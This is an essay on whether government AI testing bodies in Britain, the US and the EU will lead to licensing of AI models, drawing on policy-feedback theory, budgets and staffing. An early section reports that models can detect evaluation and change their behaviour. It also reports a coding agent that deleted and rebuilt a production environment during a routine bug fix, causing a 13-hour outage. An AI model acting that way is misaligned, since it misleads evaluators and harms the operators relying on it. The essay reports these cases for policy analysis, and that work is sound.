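# Do Government AI Testing Bodies Lead to Licensing or Replace It? Capacity, Political Allies and Institutional Drift

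## What government AI testing bodies do and what is disputed about their effects

Government AI testing bodies are public organisations that evaluate advanced AI models, often before the developer releases them. The United Kingdom and the United States each set one up in 2023, and the European Union followed in 2024 with an office that has wider powers. The British and American bodies have no legal power to stop a release, whatever their tests find. People who follow AI policy disagree about whether testing will lead to licensing or replace it. Under licensing, nobody may release a model until an authority approves it.

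### What a test involves

Before releasing a model, the developer gives testers access to it, sometimes in a version with weakened refusals so that they can also measure abilities the refusals would hide. To test hacking, they usually give the model software with known flaws to find and exploit. To test biology, they may have experts mark its answers to questions and its laboratory plans. In separate tests, they try to get past the model's safeguards with prompts. The testers compare the scores with those of earlier models or human specialists and report to the developer and to officials, who may or may not publish anything.

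The bodies also test models that are already public. The British AI Security Institute measured the hacking skills of two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models performed about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months the institute had measured through most of 2025. Its American counterpart assessed one of the two, GLM-5.2, after the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026. Because the model was already public, the assessment could warn users but could not keep it out of circulation.

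Such tests have limits. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) found that safety practice concentrates on laboratory evaluation before deployment and leaves a gap once a system is running in a real organisation. Its example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Both problems would also affect a licensing system, because its decisions would depend on test evidence.

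### Voluntary access, access-only mandates and licensing

The same test can take place under different legal arrangements. One is voluntary access, in which a company chooses to let testers in. The US standards agency NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology) made such agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not cover every leading company or provide for public transparency about the results. Google, xAI and Microsoft have also submitted models, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

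An access-only mandate is a law that makes developers submit models for government testing but gives no power to delay or stop release. None of the three jurisdictions has one in pure form. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. If Congress made the access compulsory and kept section 3(c), it would create an access-only mandate. President Biden's order of October 2023 went part of the way. It imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to the law firm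 Linklaters, but these required companies to report on their own tests, not to hand over the model. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

AI-enabled medical devices, a neighbouring product, are already licensed in the United States. Before selling one, a manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety and efficacy and obtain marketing authorisation. Rost counts more than 1,250 authorised devices by early 2025. The FDA can later order label changes or withdraw the authorisation. No US statute treats general AI models this way, although a Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, would (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

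In practice, an access-only mandate differs from licensing in who bears the consequences of delay and uncertainty. If testers are short of staff or their results are ambiguous, a developer under an access-only mandate still releases the model on the planned date. Under licensing, the release waits, which gives the developer a strong reason to press for a faster answer or a lower standard. Licensing also requires the developer to show that the model is acceptable, whereas under an access-only mandate officials have to find a danger and persuade somebody to act on it. An agency that grants licences also shares the blame for whatever it approved, which a body that only reports can largely avoid.

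Some arrangements fall between these. A government can have the power to block particular models without requiring approval for all of them. Developers may also wait for government consent even though no statute requires a licence, which is de facto licensing.

### The three bodies as of December 2026

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023, the same year it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, created by ministerial decision, and no act of Parliament gives it access to models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the UK created the institute to monitor risks but, unlike the EU, did not regulate the development of the most advanced models.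 The government elected in 2024 promised to do so but had not by July 2025, when the paper was written. In October 2026 the institute still described itself as a research organisation with "priority access to top models" and research partnerships with developers. This wording implies agreement, so access in the UK is best classed as voluntary.

The American body has changed its name more often. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the EA Crux Project, an online reference source. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The last change matches a wider one in federal vocabulary. That month, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta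 and Heckman, 2026) reported on a cable that extended the president's preferred term to emails, speeches and official titles.

Executive action created CAISSI, and NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, provides for "voluntary agreements" with developers. Its place in the government is not fully settled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre and that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior people to the White House. CAISSI is also not central to the new framework in the June order. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to fall under the framework, and the head of NIST is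 only consulted.

Access in the United States is still voluntary on paper, but in practice it is better described as requested under pressure. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* presents the framework as "voluntary" in name only. The Center is an advocacy organisation and a critic of the administration, but Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), which comes from a forecasting firm, also concluded that OpenAI had acted under pressure. It is harder to judge how far the pressure is built into the framework itself, because the administration has not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists among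 the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments, a question whose answer would matter a good deal to AISI.

The EU AI Office is a regulator that may also test models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set it up within its directorate for digital policy by a decision of January 2024, and the office has kept its name. Its main powers come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adopted the same year. Article 92 allows the office to evaluate a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, if the developer's documents leave its compliance unclear or there is a systemic risk to investigate. The Commission can demand access to the model for this evaluation and fine a developer that refuses. Under Article 93, it can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The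 office therefore has more than an access-only mandate, because a bad result can have legal consequences, but this is not licensing, because developers need no approval before release.

The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that a July 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and credit scoring. The delay does not apply to general-purpose models, which fall under a separate chapter. Developers' duties under that chapter began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Of the three bodies, only the AI Office can compel access by law, and by December 2026 it had held that power for four months.

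### The rival predictions

The optimistic prediction for supporters of licensing is that testing builds what a licensing authority would later need. Such an authority has to know what to measure and what threshold to set. It also needs people who can run the tests and a way to protect trade secrets during testing. A testing body can work all of this out before anyone has to fight over whether to grant a veto. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) made a version of this case in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, within days of the June order. She argues that the order creates the scaffolding of a workable regulatory regime but fails to make the regime mandatory. The SAFE AI Act, one of the bills now before Congress, fits the prediction well because it would give new powers to the existing centre.

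The opposite prediction is that a testing body settles into its role and makes licensing less likely. A body that depends on voluntary access has to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it. Those companies get a government evaluation without a government veto, and may well want to keep it that way. Legislators who want to avoid a hard vote can point out that the state is already testing. CAISI's official mission offers some support for this view. NIST describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and tasks it with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. However, a mission statement is weak evidence of how an organisation behaves, and the regulation this one mentions is foreign.

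Much of the evidence is consistent with testing bodies either leading to licensing or replacing it. For example, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A future licensing authority may be gaining a powerful ally, or OpenAI may be backing the form of oversight it finds easiest to live with. It would help to see whether OpenAI supports or resists a power to block once a bill contains one.

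Testing may also have little effect in either direction, with licensing depending instead on accidents, elections and jumps in what models can do. The American events of June 2026 lend this some support, because the Commerce Department acted through export controls, a legal tool much older than any AI testing body. The MONITOR Act, the bill that would create full licensing, lends it some support too. As Hashim and colleagues point out, it relies on independent verification organisations for testing, where the SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators. If licensing can arrive without using the testing body's staff or methods, the claim that testing helped bring it about looks much weaker. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveys laws passed in California, New York and Illinois that are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so government testing is not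 the only starting point for regulation.

Political scientists have names for the processes at issue here.

- **Policy feedback** is the effect of an existing policy on the interests, resources and beliefs that shape later policy: a town opens a free bus line, people take jobs along the route, and a few years later no candidate dares to close it.
- **Layering** means adding new rules or bodies on top of existing ones without removing them, as when a school introduces an attendance app and keeps the paper register.
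- **Drift** is a change in what a rule achieves because circumstances moved and the rule did not; a parking fine that nobody has raised for thirty years deters fewer drivers every year.
- **Conversion** means turning an existing rule or body to a purpose it was not made for, in the way that a driving licence became the card people show to prove their age in a bar.

Almost all the evidence about AI testing comes from about three years of voluntary access, which limits what anyone can infer about compelled testing. Companies that volunteer may differ from those that would have to be forced, and testers who can lose their access may ask for less than testers with a legal right to it. Skills that a body acquired with help from a developer's engineers might not carry over to a developer that contests every request. The record also has gaps because CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how particular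 systems performed, a change that Congress began to ask about in August 2026. NIST still publishes the centre's draft guidance on evaluation methods for comment.

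## How a policy changes the politics that follow it

Both the optimistic and pessimistic predictions about testing bodies assume that once a government has a policy, the policy changes who has power and what they want. Political scientists began to study this closely in the 1980s, mostly through pensions and welfare programmes. One early case was the pension the United States paid to Union veterans of the Civil War.

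The sociologist Theda Skocpol told the history of Civil War pensions in *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992). As Congress made the pensions more generous, the Bureau of Pensions grew into one of the largest federal agencies. More veterans joined their main organisation, the Grand Army of the Republic, which set up a committee in Washington to lobby on pensions. Skocpol concluded that carrying out a policy can expand the capacities of the state, because officials build an administration that they can use again. She also concluded that a policy can change which groups exist, what they want and how well they can fight for it.

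Middle-class reformers also regarded the pensions as a scandalous case of party patronage, which made them wary of large federal social programmes in the decades before the New Deal. Although the pensions gained a strong lobby, they made their most natural successor harder to pass, which their supporters would not have wanted. Similarly, AI testing might become popular in its own right without making licensing any more popular.

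### Resources and interpretations

Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, reviewed Skocpol's book and three others and sorted the ways policies shape politics into two kinds. Resource effects come from the money, authority, access and incentives that a policy provides. Interpretive effects come from what people learn from a policy, including whether they notice it and whom they credit or blame for it. Either kind can affect officials, organised groups or the wider public. The examples in this table all come from his article.

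| Group | Resource effects | Interpretive effects |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Sweden already ran public works when the Depression came, and could build on them to create jobs | Officials who had used social insurance for one risk tended to reach for it again |
| Organised groups | Swedish unions ran the unemployment funds, which gave workers a reason to join | American reformers took Civil War pensions as a warning |
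| The public | American workers planned their retirement around the public pension | Voters notice income tax more than taxes hidden in prices |

Unlike Sweden, Britain entered the Depression with an administration for unemployment insurance, which was much better suited to expanding benefits than to running public works. An AI testing body's existing capacity may likewise make some next steps easier than others, since people who are good at measuring a model's hacking skills are not necessarily good at deciding whether to forbid its release.

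Pierson acknowledged that a competent civil service has many causes, and that earlier policies explain little where officials can easily move general skills from one field to another. He expected feedback to matter mainly for specialised skills, in fields where the government must oversee complex activities and intrude a good deal to do so. AI testing seems to fit that description better than most of the welfare programmes he discussed.

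Policies also give their opponents reasons to organise. In the early 1970s Congress passed regulatory laws that applied to many industries. Pierson cites the political scientist David Vogel, who argued that these laws made business executives more aware of their common interests. The executives responded by forming or reviving organisations that represented many industries, including the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce.

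Pierson's main complaint about the field was that nobody knew how often policy feedback occurred. Persuasive examples were easy to find, but scholars had mostly studied single cases and had said little about the conditions under which feedback does not occur.

### Why early steps count for more

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explained more precisely why policies last. A process has increasing returns when each step makes another in the same direction more likely, because switching paths keeps getting harder. He took four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur's work on competing technologies, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI testing.

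- Large set-up costs: people who have paid a lot to start something want to keep using it. A government that has built secure facilities for testing models has a reason to test more of them.
- Learning effects: people get better at what they do repeatedly. Testers and developers who have worked through several models together need less time for the next.
- Coordination effects: an option becomes more useful as others adopt it. If several governments accept the same tests, a developer can prepare for all of them at once.
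- Adaptive expectations: people back the option they expect to win. Developers who expect testing to stay voluntary will hire people to manage voluntary testing, and will then have one more reason to keep it that way.

A mathematical model called the Pólya urn shows how such a process behaves. An urn holds one red and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. If that ball is red, the urn now holds two red and one black, and the chance of red rises to 2/3. A second red raises it to 3/4. If the third ball is black, the urn holds three red and two black, and the chance of red falls to 3/5.

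The first draw raised the share of red balls from 50% to 67%. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, another red raises the share only to 50.5%. Early draws also have more effect on the share of red that the urn eventually settles at. Before the first draw, every final share between zero and one is equally likely. After one red draw, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority, and after two it has an 87.5% chance. With 50 balls of each colour, one more red raises that chance only from 50% to about 54%. With coin tosses, an early run of heads has no influence on later tosses, so the share of heads drifts back towards half.

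If red stands for voluntary testing, black for testing with legal powers, and each draw for one government's choice, then by December 2026 Britain and the United States had drawn red and the European Union had drawn black. The percentages are no use as forecasts, because some governments have far more influence than others and any of them can reverse its choice. But if the real process is even roughly similar, details of the first few agreements, such as whether testers may publish their results, could matter more than they seemed to at the time.

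Old-age pensions show how strong these effects can become. Under Social Security, the American public pension, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Switching to private accounts would have made one generation pay twice, for its parents and for itself, and Pierson attributes President Reagan's failure to restructure the system partly to this. In Britain, Conservative and Labour governments had alternated too often for a mature earnings-related scheme to develop, so Margaret Thatcher's government faced a much smaller double payment and was able to move provision towards the private sector. Nothing in AI testing locks people in as strongly as Social Security does. Replacing voluntary testing with licensing would upset some working relationships and waste some preparation.

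The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that people rarely get stuck with a bad option when a better one is available, because investors can profit by backing whatever will win in the long run. Pierson replied that this works poorly in politics, where nobody can patent a good institution or raise venture capital for it, politicians look ahead only a few years, and most legislatures have rules that favour the status quo. His reply is convincing for laws, although he doesn't measure how strong the effect is. Researchers also risk seeing increasing returns everywhere. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, noted that the term had spread to almost any process in which somebody could claim to find them. A testing body might survive for ten years only because it is cheap and nobody has bothered to close it.

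### When an institution strengthens or weakens its own support

Increasing returns explain the persistence of institutions better than their collapse. *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) uses game theory to explain both. It starts from a self-enforcing institution, in which everyone does best by behaving as the others expect. As the institution operates, it gradually changes things such as wealth, skills and loyalties, which Greif and Laitin call quasi-parameters. People treat these as fixed from day to day, and a small change in one does not alter anyone's behaviour. An institution is self-reinforcing if these changes widen the range of circumstances in which people would keep to it, and self-undermining if they narrow that range.

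Their example of self-undermining is medieval Genoa. The city's two main clans kept the peace because each was strong enough to deter the other. Peace brought trade, which made the city richer but also a bigger prize for whichever clan could seize it, and both clans spent heavily on fortifications and followers. From 1154 the emperor Frederick Barbarossa threatened northern Italy, which gave the clans a reason to hold together. Genoa had been peaceful without any such threat before 1154, but when wars in Germany drew Frederick away in 1164, it fell into a long civil war. In Venice the clans shared the gains from trade more evenly, so growing wealth gave them more reason to protect the system.

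Cooperation is weak evidence of whether the underlying support is growing or shrinking. This is true of the peace and prosperity a visitor would have seen in Genoa in 1160, and of a developer's unbroken record of giving testers access.

A small worked example makes this clearer. It is an illustration in the spirit of Greif and Laitin, not a model from their paper. A developer has to decide whether to let government testers into a new model. Refusing would save it a cost c in staff time, delay and the risk of leaks. Agreeing keeps it in good standing, which is worth v in every later round, after subtracting the costs of those rounds. The developer values a gain in the next round at a fraction d of the same gain now. The later gains are then worth dv + d²v + d³v and so on, which adds up to dv/(1 − d). The developer keeps giving access as long as

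c ≤ dv/(1 − d)

Suppose c is 10 and d is 0.9. If v is 2, the later gains are 0.9 × 2 ÷ 0.1 = 18, which is more than c, so the developer gives access. If v is 1, the gains are only 9, and it refuses. The developer starts refusing once v falls below about 1.11. So v could fall from 2 to 1.2 over several years without a single refusal, and a further fall to 1.1 would then end the arrangement.

Testing can itself change v, which rises if testers find dangerous flaws that the developer's own staff missed, or if government departments start to prefer tested models. If v reached 5, access would survive any cost up to 45, so the arrangement could withstand a much worse quarrel than before. But v falls if the developer learns to run the same tests itself, or if officials use a result against it. Good testers may cause some of this decline, because a developer needs them less as it learns from them.

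A developer that doubts the testing body will still exist in a few years gives less weight to later rounds, so d is lower. With v at 2, lowering d from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the later gains from 18 to 8, and the developer refuses. This is one reason repeated reorganisation could damage a testing body that depends on goodwill, even if its staff do the same work throughout.

If the law requires access and sets a fine F for refusing, the developer gives access as long as c ≤ F + dv/(1 − d). With v at 1, a fine of 1 is just enough to secure access. Developers might therefore keep complying with compulsory tests that they would have abandoned under a voluntary system. But a developer that can't refuse without being fined also has a reason to lobby against the law. Nearly all the AI evidence comes from voluntary access, so it is of little use for judging how strongly developers would lobby.

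The example also separates support for testing from support for licensing. A high v keeps voluntary testing alive, but it could leave both sides content to go no further. If v falls and an important developer walks out, officials lose cooperation they had come to rely on and may ask the legislature for the power to require it. A voluntary system that undermines itself could therefore lead to a compulsory one, or it could simply end.

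Greif and Laitin criticised Pierson for not similarly distinguishing between the returns from a policy and the support for it. They pointed out that a successful public pension helps people live longer and gives them less reason to have children. The scheme then pays out less relative to what people put in, yet its political support grows because there are more old people to vote for it.

### What studies have found

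The best-known evidence for feedback comes from older Americans. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Campbell used survey data to examine their political activity as Social Security grew. The pension gave them income and free time, made them more interested in politics and turned them into a group that parties and lobbies could appeal to. When politicians proposed cuts to Social Security and Medicare (public health insurance for older people) in the 1980s and 1990s, older people were the only age group that wrote to their representatives in large numbers.

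Her findings on income are the most persuasive. Richer people usually take more part in politics, but poorer pensioners, who get a larger share of their income from Social Security, were more likely than richer ones to vote, write to officials or donate money with the programme in mind. Free time alone would not produce that pattern. Campbell (2012) later reviewed the research on how policies affect the mass public, but the review focused on social policy in the United States and Europe, which is a narrow base for conclusions about technology regulation.

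Surveys leave some doubt about cause and effect. Oregon came closer to an experiment in 2008, when it used a lottery to offer places in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Baicker and Finkelstein (2019) found that Medicaid raised turnout in that year's presidential election by about 7 percent, though the increase did not last long.

Many policies never gain defenders like these. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) traces what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them. Airline deregulation lasted, partly because airlines reorganised their business around open competition. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes, but later Congresses opened new ones. Galvin and Thurston draw on this and related work in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*. They accept that a policy can last if it leads important groups to make new investments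 or wins over former opponents, but argue that policies do not create these conditions automatically.

Patashnik and Julian Zelizer (2013) studied why policy feedback often falls short of what a policy's supporters expect. They concluded that feedback depends on the goals of politicians and interest groups and on the political climate, as well as on the policy's design. Opponents can anticipate feedback and try to prevent it. Republicans did this with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance reform, by working to discredit it while it still had few beneficiaries.

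Jacobs and Mettler, in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, studied public opinion about the same law and found that feedback does not occur everywhere and that other political influences can offset it. They followed the same people over time, as some of them gained insurance. Those who gained insurance or received subsidies were more likely to say that the law had improved access to care. This effect is fairly modest for a law that gave millions of people health insurance.

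Other researchers have studied policies that create their own opposition. Daugbjerg and Kay (2020), in *Policy feedback and pathways*, describe how the field first concentrated on self-reinforcing policies and only more recently turned to self-undermining ones. Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, argued that negative feedback is probably very common. Their 2015 article describes three ways it can arise: a policy may impose losses that organised groups did not foresee, politicians may turn voters' dislike of losses against the policy, or alternatives may appear that were not available when the policy began. The article develops and illustrates a theory but does not estimate how often any of this happens.

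European biofuels policy is an example of unforeseen losses. Grace Skogstad's 2017 study found that farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups all supported the policy in its early years. Some of them turned against it as its effects on land use and food prices became clearer. The EU then reduced its support for biofuels but did not end it.

### Which parts apply to AI testing

Feedback among large groups of voters is the best-documented kind, but also the least likely to occur with AI testing. Social Security sends people money every month, while a testing body gives most people nothing they would notice, and nobody sees a disaster that its work prevents. Pierson, following the political scientist Douglas Arnold, holds that voters respond to a policy only if they can see some result and trace it to a government decision, and AI testing usually meets neither condition.

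American welfare reform shows that the public can respond weakly to a policy that few people encounter. In 1996 President Clinton, a Democrat, signed a law that added time limits and work requirements to cash assistance, much as the public had wanted. Soss and Schram (2007) found that voters became no more willing to spend money on welfare and no more favourable to the Democrats. One likely reason is that most people neither received this assistance nor knew anyone who did. Even fewer people have contact with an AI testing body.

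An accident could quickly draw public attention to testing. Crewed shuttle flights kept the public interested in space, as NASA's supporters had hoped, but that attention also made the loss of the *Challenger* far more damaging to the agency. If a model caused serious harm after a government body had tested it, people might conclude that the testers needed the power to stop releases, or that testing was a waste of money.

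The effects on companies should be stronger than in most of the cases researchers have studied, because a handful of developers would bear most of the costs and can organise easily. American clean energy policy is a closer comparison than pensions. Leah Stokes (2020) found that electric utilities and fossil fuel interests stepped up their opposition to state clean energy laws once they realised how much these could cost them. Developers who support testing today may change their minds when a test first causes them a substantial loss.

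Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, applies a related argument to the AI industry. He assumes that officials learn about AI's harms mainly as the technology spreads. But the industry grows at the same time and turns its wealth into political influence, so by the time officials know which rules are needed, they may no longer be able to pass them. The first companies to succeed can also lobby for standards that favour their own technology. One of his suggestions is that legislators create an AI agency early, though he acknowledges that the industry might capture it.

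Callander's essay is theoretical, and his main supporting example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. Still, the essay identifies a real drawback of waiting. Supporters of licensing who hope that testing will lead to it need officials to gain knowledge faster than developers gain influence. After a few years of testing without legal powers, the government might know much more about AI but be no more able to act on what it has learned.

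Feedback through expert learning applies better to AI testing. Pierson expected learning from earlier policies to matter most when few people make the decisions and the subject is technical, and both are true of AI testing. He also expected it to matter mainly at the stage when officials draw up the options. He thought other forces, such as elections and party coalitions, would usually decide whether a subject reached the agenda and which option won.

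Amenta and colleagues (1987) studied unemployment insurance in five American states and attributed Wisconsin's early adoption partly to a network of experts there who already had experience with such proposals. But experts achieved little in states where the legislature did not strongly support the idea. By analogy, a testing body is more likely to influence what a licensing bill contains, such as its thresholds and required tests, than whether the bill passes.

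Officials can sometimes sustain a policy without much public support. Martha Derthick's 1979 history of Social Security describes how administrators defended the program during the Second World War, when it still had few pensioners to speak up for it. The testing bodies might be in a similar position, although Social Security had a statute behind it and could expect millions of future beneficiaries.

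Greif and Laitin's theory needs the least adjustment because it already deals with a few powerful parties whose individual choices matter. But it is hard to test with only three governments and a few leading developers. Researchers cannot run the kind of statistical comparison that worked for pensioners, and one company's change of policy could change the overall result. The most informative cases will be those in which cooperation has serious disadvantages. If a developer continued to give access after a bad result had delayed one of its launches, that would be better evidence of a self-reinforcing arrangement than several years of tests that caused it little trouble.

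## Staff, money and expertise: what testing builds and what licensing would still lack

Pierson expected feedback to matter most where the government needs specialised skills. A testing body could therefore shape a later licensing law just by employing the few officials who know how to evaluate a model. But to build that staff, the body needs money from legislators as well as a mandate, and it has to hire specialists whom AI companies would pay far more and keep them long enough to learn the work.

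### The money so far

The US Congress funds most programmes in two steps. An authorisation sets a programme up in law and limits how much it may receive, and an appropriation provides the money. CAISI has had appropriations without an authorisation. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports the same amount for each of the two previous years. ABC News puts CAISI's funding at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget.

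The centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, adds half of the loan to the centre's appropriation to get a working budget of about $15 million. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, including $16 million to expand testing. IFP estimated that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and that $84 million would pay for all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. IFP wants a bigger centre, so the higher figure deserves some caution, but it published the assumptions behind both estimates.

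In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would authorise the centre for the first time and allow it $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman also wanted more money for the centre but did not want to endanger the bill. At a hearing in July the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the centre could use more resources.

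The leading figures in this debate all favoured more money, but the House Science Committee left the amount at $20 million while adding work. Its record lists successful amendments on standards for AI agents, on tracking AI systems that do AI research, and on research into explaining how models reach their outputs. The sponsor of an amendment on repaying the centre's loans withdrew it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a separate, broader House bill would provide $300 million over fiscal 2027 to 2029. That bill would also override state AI laws, which makes it harder to pass.

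Britain has funded its institute more generously. In 2025 AISI's website listed funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. That is about $161 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which is more than the House bill would authorise for CAISSI over six years. Even if the Treasury spread the increase over four years, it alone would be worth about four times CAISSI's annual appropriation each year.

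The same British package includes £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure. Some of the government's future AI experts will therefore work outside AISI. A licensing authority would have to draw on several organisations, or compete with them for the same people.

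The amounts are small by government standards in both countries. A testing body's budget lets it learn but does little to protect it from a minister who wants to abolish it. Closing a body with a few dozen staff would upset few voters, unlike closing Skocpol's Bureau of Pensions, though it would also save almost nothing.

### Hiring people and keeping them

Pay is the most obvious difficulty. IFP based its estimates on the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, which was $195,200 in 2025. Pensions, other benefits and overheads bring the total to about $350,000 a person. Special routes allow higher salaries for senior scientists, but the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* estimates that federal pay reaches a maximum of about $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers even to average AI specialists. The report also describes federal hiring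 as slow and bureaucratic. The institute is close to the Trump administration, so supporters of regulation are not the only ones who complain that the government lacks capacity.

The House bill addresses part of this. As introduced, it would let the Commerce Secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary. The limit of 15 applies only to this special route, and the centre could hire any number of ordinary employees. But the specialists AI companies compete for hardest are the most likely to need the special route. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit, then withdrew it for much the same reason as the amendment on money. A Senate bill would also expand the authority to hire such experts.

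In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. They consider its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against spreading them across too many tasks. AISI has had steady funding and a stable place in its department, so its success is weak evidence of how a body without either would fare.

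Kratsios wants the American centre to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", limited periods in government before they return to industry or research. The centre can also bring people in without hiring them permanently. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to apply as guest researchers as well as for federal jobs, and IFP suggests borrowing staff from other agencies.

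Short stays bring in recent knowledge, but they use up a lot of time in training. Suppose a new tester needs six months to become fully useful. Testers who stay for four years spend an eighth of their time learning the job, while those who stay for two spend a quarter. With two-year stays, a team of 20 would have about five people still learning at any time, and experienced staff would have to stop their own work to teach them. Short stays would harm a licensing authority more than a testing body, because the official who starts on an application may leave before it is decided.

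The American centre has had trouble keeping even its directors. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns and dismissed him within days. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites the Washington Post in attributing his dismissal to his past work at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His replacement, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, left in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He still held both jobs in November, when ABC News reported that the centre had also lost other staff.

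Burns's dismissal, if the account of it is right, is more worrying for the centre than an ordinary resignation. People who know the most advanced models well have usually worked for one of a few developers. An administration that rejects candidates because it is quarrelling with their former employer will have very few qualified people to choose from. Candidates may also hesitate to leave a well-paid job if a dispute they have no part in could end the new one within a week.

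### Know-how that outlasts the staff

A testing body keeps some of its knowledge when employees leave. AISI, for example, publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. A future licensing authority could start with the same software and recruit people who already know it. Inspect is probably the best example in AI testing of Pierson's coordination effects.

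CAISI puts much of its knowledge into written guidance. NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it. Uplift is hard to measure because testers have to decide what the comparison group may use, how skilled the participants should be and how long to give them. Once officials have worked through these choices in public, legislators could refer to the guidance in a licensing law instead of starting again.

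Other knowledge is harder to write down. IFP points out that an evaluator may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to tell whether it failed because it lacked the ability or because the test question was faulty. The score also depends on the tools and instructions around the model, so testers have to experiment before they can be confident they have seen its best performance. An experienced tester learns to recognize suspiciously low scores that a replacement with only the manual may accept.

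IFP expects a well-built test to last many years without major changes, which would let the centre hire many engineers early and move them to other work later. This seems optimistic for fields such as hacking, where models have improved so quickly that a test can become too easy soon after it is finished. If tests become outdated quickly, the centre will need its engineers permanently, and less of its spending on old tests will still be useful when a licensing law arrives.

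Computing equipment appears to be a smaller problem than staff. IFP puts computing costs at only 8% of what the centre spends on personnel and overheads, partly because running a model takes far less computing than training one. Testers can also use a developer's own systems as long as the two sides cooperate. But a licensing authority might need its own secure equipment to check a result that a developer disputes, and IFP's percentage could then be too low. AISI is better placed here because it has priority access to Britain's public supercomputers.

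### Expertise, reputation and autonomy

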